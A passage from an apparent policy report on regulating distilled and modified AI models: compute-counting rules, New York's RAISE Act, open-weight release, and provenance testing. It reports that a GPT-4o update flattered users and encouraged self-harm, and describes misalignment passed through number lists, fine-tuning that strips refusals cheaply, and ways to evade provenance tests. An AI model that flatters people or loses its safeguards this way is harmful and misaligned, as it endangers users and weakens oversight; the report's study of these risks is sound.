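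### A provider's own small versions

AI companies routinely distil their large models into cheaper ones. When a developer distils its own systemic-risk model into a small version that can run on a laptop, the Commission's lifecycle rule normally treats both as the same model. The developer's continuing duty to assess systemic risks therefore covers the small version.

If the phone maker produced an equally capable student from another company's weights, that student would not belong to the teacher's lifecycle. Users might be unable to tell it apart from the developer's own small model, but only the developer's model would automatically come with systemic-risk duties.

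The lifecycle rule is less clear when a student has a large pre-training run of its own. The developer in the American example, whose model has 1 trillion weights, might train an 8-billion-weight student from random weights on 10 trillion tokens, using the teacher's probabilities throughout. The student's own training would take about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer could argue that this was a new foundational run, and that the student is therefore a new model far below the systemic-risk threshold.

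A regulator could reply that the developer must also count the compute used to run the teacher. Calculating probabilities takes about two operations per weight for each token, so running this teacher over 10 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. The annex expressly covers a teacher that generates private training data, but not one that only calculates probabilities for existing text. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which favours the regulator. The Commission should settle this explicitly, because otherwise the status of an 8-billion-parameter model could depend on which kind of distillation its developer used.

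### New York's clause and its removal

New York's original RAISE Act explicitly addressed distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

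The $5 million floor was high. At $2 an hour for a chip performing 500 trillion operations per second, that sum buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 23 trillion tokens. Three passes over DeepSeek's samples would have cost about $2,600 for a student of that size. The clause would not have covered DeepSeek's students in any case, because R1 took far fewer than 10^26 operations. Only the final training run counted toward the $5 million, so a firm could have paid $10 million for a teacher's answers and $4 million to train on them and still stayed below the floor.

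The Act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Several kinds of student would have fallen outside this:

- a student as large as its teacher
- a small model that learned only one of the teacher's skills
- a model trained through reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its answers
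- a student of a distilled model, because the clause covered only distillation from a model that had itself passed the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds.

Most makers of distilled models would have had no duties under the Act, even if their models had qualified as frontier models. The duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A firm that spent $6 million on each qualifying distilled model would have had to make 17 of them to pass that threshold. The clause would mainly have stopped the largest companies from treating their own expensive small models as exempt.

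The original Act also placed duties on the developer of the teacher model. A large developer had to describe how it tested whether someone could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also had to report unauthorised use of its model within 72 hours if the incident showed an increased risk of such harm. A company that discovered a competitor secretly distilling its model might therefore have had to tell the state.

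The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article, and Cooley confirms that the new definition of a frontier model leaves out distillation. Based on the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the original bill was due to take effect on about 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law. The governor signed the amendment eight days later, so the distillation clause may have been in effect for about a week.

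Under the new text, a student that starts from random weights is a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. The teacher's compute does not count, because a teacher that supplies only answers is not an earlier version of the student. Unauthorised use is also no longer a reportable incident by itself. The new definition of a reportable incident covers access to a model's weights only if that access leads to death or injury.

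### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can read the teacher's answers before training on them, but this check can fail to prevent unwanted behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes this effect, called subliminal learning, which was found in experiments first reported in 2025.

In one experiment, researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than plain numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Before fine-tuning, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so about 60 per cent of the time, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned an animal.

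The misaligned teacher discussed earlier also wrote only numbers, yet its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of open-ended questions, compared with none from the original model.

The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Training a Qwen student on numbers written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not reliably give it the teacher's preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, apparently because OpenAI began training both from the same initial weights. Showing a model the numbers in a prompt, without training it on them, did not transfer the preference either.

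The researchers offer a mathematical explanation. A teacher that has just acquired a trait has the same weights as before, plus a small change. If a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher on any material, a small enough training step cannot move its weights away from the teacher's and will generally move them closer, which also moves the student towards the trait. With different starting weights, the same numbers push the student in an unrelated direction. The proof covers only a single very small step, and a preference for owls is much simpler than an ability to plan a cyberattack, so the experiments don't show that every trait passes this way.

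DeepSeek's students started from Qwen and Llama weights, so they probably did not pick up hidden traits from R1 through this route. They could still learn anything the samples openly contained, such as biased answers.

The hidden route is a bigger concern among derivatives of the same open-weight model. Suppose one firm fine-tunes the developer's model and accidentally makes it misaligned, then uses it to write harmless-looking contract summaries and sells them as training data. A second firm that trains its own copy of the developer's model on those summaries could acquire the misalignment without receiving the first firm's weights. An inspector who read every summary might find nothing wrong. Testing the second firm's model would be more useful, as would a record of which model wrote the data.

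### Distillation without the teacher's consent

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly training their models on answers from its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it says violated its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

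| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and coordinating software tools |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train its own small student models, which performed strongly. MiniMax's alleged total is about 16 times that number. DeepSeek's alleged campaign was less than a fifth the size of its R1 dataset, but some of the exchanges had a different purpose. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against detailed criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have produced a finished answer, which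 would provide training examples even if Claude's actual reasoning remained hidden.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. But its post does not include the underlying records or any reply from the three companies, so outsiders cannot check the attribution from the post alone. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips.

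Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, places Anthropic's accusation within a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used when a company applies it to its own models. It objects to false accounts and broken contract terms, which a rule about derivative models would not normally address. A student model could be just as dangerous whether or not its developer had permission to make it.

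Anthropic's one safety argument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a competitor that collects only programming answers gives its student no examples of Claude refusing to help with a biological weapon. The subliminal learning experiments also suggest that those answers would not transfer the refusals to a student with a different base model. But Anthropic reports no tests of the accused companies' models, and a competitor could add its own safety training, so a regulator would need tests of the student before concluding that it lacks a safeguard.

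The European Commission's method of counting compute is the same whether or not the teacher's developer consents. If MiniMax pre-trained its own model and offered it in the EU, MiniMax would be that model's provider, and Anthropic would not become responsible for it. On 11 March 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic's post, the New York legislature finished work on the amendment that removed the distillation clause. The governor signed it later that month.

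### Should the student carry the teacher's duties?

One view is that a distilled model is a separate product, and that regulators should judge it by what it can do. DeepSeek's distilled models support this view, since they were trained on the same samples but scored from 29 to 73 per cent on the same mathematics competition. It would make little sense to give the smallest one the duties of a frontier model just because a frontier model generated its training data.

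Many student models also have more than one teacher. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A model trained on the public web may have thousands of teachers, because people post models' answers online. If each teacher's duties passed to the student, the student's maker might be unable to work out what they were.

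The opposing view is that a close imitation should not escape regulation just because its maker copied the teacher's answers instead of its weights. This argument is strongest when the student matches the teacher on the abilities that justified regulating the teacher. If a frontier model can help an amateur design a dangerous virus, and a student costing a few thousand dollars can do the same, the public faces a similar danger from both. The student may be more dangerous, because it can run on cheap hardware and may lack the teacher's refusals.

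The original New York clause required "similar or equivalent capabilities" to reflect this, but its cost floor would have excluded the cheap student models that worry people most. The EU's fallback for highly capable models is better designed because it ignores cost, but the Commission has to find those models itself, since their providers have no duty to notify it.

Even if the student is treated as a copy, the duties should normally fall on its maker rather than on the teacher's developer. The maker chooses the student's starting weights, filters the training data and decides whether to release the result. The teacher's developer does none of these, though it can limit suspicious accounts and withhold its model's hidden reasoning. If a developer sells its model's answers specifically for training, however, it would be reasonable to require it to tell buyers about the model's known defects.

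The better approach is to judge the student on its own capabilities and use what people know about the teacher to decide what to test. If the teacher's developer found that its model could help with cyberattacks, the maker of a student trained on its programming answers should test for that before release, even if training the student took very little compute. If both models started from the same weights, the maker should also test for behaviour that never appeared in the training data.

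A firm could limit the work of applying this rule by running a short set of tests on most students and a full assessment only on those that came close to their teachers. But the rule depends on knowing which model was the teacher. A company that used false accounts to get the teacher's answers would have a strong reason to leave the teacher's name out of its documentation.

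## What happens to approval conditions once the weights are public?

Many conditions that a regulator might attach to an approved model work only while the developer controls access to it. For example, a developer that serves its model through an API can close the account of a customer it suspects of misuse, but once it has published the weights, it cannot cut off people who run their own copies.

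### Six conditions before and after release

Suppose a regulator approves the developer's language model on six conditions. The table shows what the developer can do about each one.

| Condition | While the developer hosts the model | After people have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Software screens requests and answers | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers |
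| Vet customers | The developer checks identities before opening accounts | A download site can check the first recipients, but not people who get copies from them |
| Limit fine-tuning | The developer inspects the training data and refuses to run a dangerous result | Anyone with suitable hardware can train on any data |
| Patch faults | One update reaches every user | An update reaches only those who choose to install it |
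| Suspend access | The developer closes the account | The user keeps a working copy |
| Recall the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can stop distributing it, but copies remain |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

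A developer can withdraw a hosted model even faster. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

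Conditions that a developer can meet before release are more durable. Testing the model, documenting it and keeping hazardous material out of the training data don't depend on later contact with users. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The framework concludes that safety training is the only safeguard on the model that still applies after release, and that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. A developer can publish separate filters with the weights to help honest users avoid accidents, but anyone can turn the filters off.

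Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it either. Customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of closed models, and CERRE notes that a provider with many API customers may be unable to monitor everything they do. But a developer that discovers a problem with a hosted model can still act on it.

### What a licence can still do

A licence is one of the few ways a developer can try to influence how strangers use its model. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notices. A use-restricting licence also prohibits certain uses, such as surveillance or disinformation.

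In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these models, 61.4 per cent had permissive licences and only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, usually as part of the licence.

Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, have permissive licences and a separate usage policy that their model cards do not mention. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy has much force. Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights, does not require anyone to accept it, and lists all the conditions for redistribution. A firm that downloads a Qwen model under that licence could reasonably argue that it never agreed to anything else.

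Restrictions written into the licence itself are stronger, but they may depend on whether copyright protects weights, a question no court has settled. Copyright owners can stop people from copying a work without permission, so they can attach conditions to that permission. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may fall outside US copyright because software adjusts them without direct human authorship. Weights are also functional, and copyright does not protect a method of operation.

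*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that the EU's sui generis right, which protects investment in a database, could cover model weights, including those of a fine-tuned model. If so, developers could license the weights even if copyright does not protect them, but only where such a right exists.

A contract can restrict use even where no copyright exists, but it binds only people who accept it. Suppose the software firm accepts the developer's terms, trains the model on contracts and publishes the result without those terms. The phone maker then downloads that model. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can claim that the phone maker is copying them without permission. If copyright does not protect them, the developer has a claim against the software firm for breach of contract, but probably none against the phone maker, which never agreed to the terms.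 US courts have also been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link.

A licence can require everyone to pass its restrictions on, but Tse and colleagues report that restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload derivatives to sharing sites. To enforce the licence, the developer would also have to discover the breach and decide that a lawsuit was worth the cost. Licences are therefore most useful against established companies with assets and reputations to lose, and are unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

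### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act relieves some providers of open models of part of their duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require credit to the original developer, or require people to share derivatives on the same terms.
- The provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.
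- The provider does not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.
- The model is not a systemic-risk model.

A licence does not qualify for the exemption if it allows only research use or requires companies with many users to obtain a further licence. A provider also loses the exemption if people can get the model only from a site that shows them paid advertisements, or if the provider collects their personal data for anything other than security. Selling optional support does not affect the exemption.

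The Commission lets a provider verify users' identities for safety, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country. The licence can also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. So a licence that restricts use can qualify as open source under the Commission's criteria, even though many people would not call it that.

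An exempt provider does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for firms that build on its model. An exempt provider based outside the EU also does not need a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because the weights reveal little about the data.

The exemption for models published under a qualifying licence makes things harder for modifiers. An exempt developer has no duty to record its training compute in technical documentation, so a modifier may have to use one of the low fallback thresholds in the one-third test. A modifier that becomes a provider also gets the exemption if it publishes its own version under such a licence. A series of open derivatives could therefore be lawful without anyone having written technical documentation for any of them.

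Providers of systemic-risk models get no exemption, because the Commission considers an open licence insufficient for these models. It justifies the exemption by the benefits of open models for research and the economy, and by the transparency that comes from publishing them. Excluding systemic-risk models makes sense, because publishing weights lets outsiders look for dangers but does not oblige anyone to do so, and the developer cannot take the model back if they find one.

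### Who has to tell whom?

When a modifier becomes the provider of a high-risk system, Article 25(2) of the AI Act requires the original provider to help it, unless that provider clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the form and placement of such a statement are unsettled, and that the original provider might also need technical safeguards to back it up. If a sentence in the documentation is enough, every developer has a reason to include one. Firms that ignored the statement would still have to assess their high-risk systems, but without the original provider's help.

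Article 25(4) may restore part of the duty. It requires anyone who supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the necessary information and assistance. It has no waiver like the one in Article 25(2), and CERRE considers it unclear whether a supplier that has used that waiver still owes help under Article 25(4). In any case, a developer can hardly negotiate written agreements with thousands of people who downloaded its weights without contacting it.

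The modifier has no direct duty to report its changes to the original provider. Providers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, which the original provider could search for systems built on its model. But the database would not show a fine-tuned model that is not part of a high-risk system.

If the developer later finds that its model leaks personal data, it may not know whom to warn. If the software firm finds that light fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, it has no clear duty to tell the developer, which could have warned everyone else. A public list of known defects would partly solve this problem, because modifiers could check it without identifying themselves.

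### What withdrawal achieves when copies persist

The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. For an open-weight model, such an order would mainly affect people who do not yet have a copy and companies that want to obey the law. The developer would take down its own copy, large sharing sites would probably do the same, and businesses would have a strong reason to switch to another model.

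The order would be more effective for very large models, because few people can run them at home. At one byte per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would rent access from a hosting company, and a regulator could order that company to stop offering the model. Tse and colleagues see download sites and hosting companies as the main remaining places to check customers and monitor use.

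A criminal group with its own chips could keep running the model, as could a hosting company outside the regulator's reach. Derivatives with new names might also stay online, at least until someone identified them. Casper and colleagues conclude that ending official distribution can make a model much less accessible, but that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

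After a dangerous release, a government may achieve more by protecting potential targets than by trying to control copies of the model. If an open-weight model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, fixing those flaws in widely used programs protects people whichever copy an attacker uses. Protecting people from biological threats is much harder, because new defences can take years to develop.

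### Testing the worst plausible derivatives

Since a developer cannot recall published weights, the main proposed response is to test before release what others could turn the model into. The regulator would then not have to decide whether each later derivative was a new model, because the original assessment would already have covered the most dangerous derivatives people were likely to make. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required similar testing.

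Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company studied how capable a determined attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether the result would go beyond what existing models could already do (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

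The researchers removed the model's refusals almost completely while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in each field and compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" capability level. A model at the "High" level in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

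The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

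The study is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might achieve more. They did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI also designed most of the tests and decided for itself whether the results were acceptable.

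Such tests can also miss unpublished training methods. An outside tester examining DeepSeek's V3-Base in December 2024 would have had to work out how to turn it into a reasoning model like R1 a month before DeepSeek published its method. An assessment of plausible derivatives therefore needs updating as training methods improve, although the developer cannot take back weights it has already released.

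If regulators compare each model only with existing ones, small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases, as they can over successive updates. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk too. A regulator could set a fixed ceiling on risk that no release may exceed.

Casper and colleagues know of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer has reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

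Tse and colleagues would require such testing and set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones. One reason is that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone, including people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The framework also considers how well society can withstand misuse, so a model too dangerous to publish now might become acceptable after defences improve.

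Tse and colleagues recommend releasing access to medium-risk models in stages, and give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, API access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Both companies have an interest here, since Z.AI helped write the framework that praises its release and Anthropic competes with open-weight models. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not make publishing the weights reversible.

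### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

A developer could release its model with more confidence if dangerous derivatives were hard to make. Most safeguards come from training a finished model to refuse requests or to lose certain knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.

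A more promising approach is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text on biology that people could misuse. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute, and they saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, performing more than ten times better than the safeguards added after training.

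Filtering may work even better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was only as good at the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. It was also ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than a model made to forget the subject after training with a leading method.

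These are large improvements over weak safeguards, but the barrier is still low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing time. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle getting the data would be. In the specialised biology models that Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied, filtering worked, but restoring the lost abilities cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

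Fine-tuning on the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* tests would use about 1/600 of the compute needed to reach the European Commission's one-third threshold.

Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model still performed about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. In cybersecurity, filtering out knowledge that attackers need could also remove knowledge that is necessary for defence.

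A developer should get credit for filtering training data only if tests on modified versions of the model show that the filtering worked. A regulator who knows only that the developer used a filter can tell little about how much the model still learned about the filtered subject, or how quickly someone could teach it the rest.

### The dispute over open release

According to *Media Monitor*, the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in October 2026 were all closed, but open models trailed by only a few months. If a regulator requires a developer to vet and monitor the users of a closed model, people may be able to download a similarly capable open model within months and avoid both conditions.

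Duties on modifiers work reasonably well when a company sells its modified model under its own name, but badly when an anonymous person uploads a version without safeguards, and worse when someone never publishes their version.

Duties on the original developer take effect before the weights spread, but they face the same objection as SB 1047, that the developer must anticipate how strangers will modify the model. Thorough testing could also be too expensive for a university or a small company. Tse and colleagues would reduce this burden by matching the testing to the model's capabilities. A model well below the most capable closed models would need only simplified tests, while one that surpassed them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit.

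Governments could also restrict release or use. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, responded to accusations that the company wanted a ban by writing in *Our position on open-weights models* that it had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that a ban would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them.

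SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies oppose such bans. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a more cautious approach. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

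Restrictions in one country would also leave models from other countries available. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China continues to allow open releases, U.S. limits on American developers would mainly change whose models people download.

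One argument for open weights is competition. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot offer cheaper models that customers can adapt and run themselves, which puts pressure on closed developers. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, which an ordinary API does not allow. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can improve a model that its developer would never have adapted for them.

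Another argument for open weights is that users depend less on suppliers. In June 2026, a US government decision led Anthropic to disable two Claude models, and customers around the world lost access to them. Nobody could have taken away weights that customers had already downloaded. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* goes further, presenting them as essential for activists who oppose authoritarian governments.

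This independence exists for the same reason that recall fails, so a regulator cannot make recall work without ending the independence. It can, however, treat models differently according to their worst plausible derivatives. Most open-weight models would probably pass such a test, and their users would keep all these benefits. If a model failed, its developer could still give vetted researchers and security teams controlled access to study it and prepare defences, but they would need the developer's permission to keep using it.

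## Can a regulator tell which model a derivative came from?

To apply any test that compares a derivative with its parent, a regulator must know which model the parent is. For most open-weight models, that information comes only from whoever uploaded the derivative.

### Model families on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled for text generation (Ritch, 2026, in *Spanner*). *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 2,556,240 on 3 February, so the site gained about 2,400 models a day in between.

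In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped the declared family trees of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Some chains ran to nearly 40 generations, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7 per cent of downloads went to models that had been modified two or more times.

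These trees include only the parents that uploaders chose to name. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 per cent of models document no parent. The number of recorded links is also uncertain. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) gives 3.02 million links for about 1.86 million models. If 60 per cent of those models had no recorded parent, the rest would average about four links each, which suggests that the data count some links more than once.

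Other information is also lost when models are modified. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, often from restrictive to permissive, even where the parent's terms may not have allowed it. A parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Permissive labels are also unreliable. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8 per cent of 4,077 models with such labels lacked the required licence text.

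### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so they still resemble the parent's. Models trained separately start from different random values, and their weights stay almost unrelated even if both models learn from the same text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. The test shuffles the internal units of one model many times, in a way that leaves its answers unchanged, and checks whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the two models are independent, the original order has no advantage. The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. One of these models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2.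 A modification large enough to exceed the European Commission's one-third threshold can therefore still leave clear traces of the parent model.

Reordering a derivative's units can defeat this test. Zhu and colleagues have another version of the test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It still identified related models after the researchers had retrained whole layers, but it does not give an exact probability of a false match.

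Ritch's method can also compare models of different sizes and with different vocabularies. With the threshold set so that it wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it found 94 per cent of 83 known parent-child pairs. Running it on 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each costs about $30 in computing time, excluding downloads. But Ritch did not test it against anyone trying to hide a model's origin, and very long further training can make a derivative look almost unrelated to its parent.

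Ritch checked 101 declared parents on Hugging Face, and two appeared to have no connection with their supposed children. In several other cases, a different model was a closer match. Eight models whose pages named Qwen3-1.7B as the parent were much closer to that model's base version, which has had less training. Ritch does not call these labels wrong, but if they are, a regulator using them would compare the derivative with the wrong original.

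A regulator can sometimes trace a merged model to its parents. If the merge is 70 per cent model A and 30 per cent model B, each of its weights is roughly 0.7a + 0.3b, where a and b are the corresponding weights in A and B. Bin Adil and Aamir sample weights at the same positions in all three models and solve for the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The method works only if both parents are among the candidate models.

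On 15 real models, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where one was present and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. This is a good result, but the sample is small enough that a tool with a true false-match rate of almost 3 per cent could also make no false matches in 107 comparisons.

False matches can cause harm. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied copying, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst error a tool can make, so their tool returns no verdict when the evidence is weak.

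### Comparing answers

A regulator can test a derivative that is available only through an API by sending it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use short random prompts with no obvious continuation and measure how often the derivative chooses the same next token as its suspected parent and as unrelated control models. If the derivative agrees with the suspected parent on 45 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 30 per cent, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, provided the test used enough prompts.

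When tried on more than 600 models, this test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. However, the largest model had only 4 billion weights, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Heavy fine-tuning also makes the test less sensitive.

Results are much worse on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), it includes merged and distilled models, as well as models that run with role-playing instructions or retrieve documents. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces small typing errors into each question and compares how the two models' answers change. It beat the other query-only methods that need no training, but found only 40 per cent of derivatives at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

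Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate is too high for searching a whole site. Suppose 2,000 of the 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face descend from the developer's model. If the benchmark results held across the site, Ritch's method would find 1,880 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 other models. Han and colleagues' method would find 800 and also wrongly flag about 4,400. A regulator could use either method to choose models for closer inspection, but not to decide who has broken a rule.

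*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives much stronger evidence when the original developer cooperates. A model tends to predict text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier, and its derivatives inherit this pattern. The developer checks whether the suspect model shows the same pattern on the developer's training data. If the developer shuffled that data before training, an independent model should not show this pattern except by chance. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a strong match by chance was at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

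The developer needs a record of the order in which it used its training data, which a regulator could require it to keep. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its actual derivative. Similar answers alone are therefore poor evidence that one model came from another.

### Fingerprints placed before release

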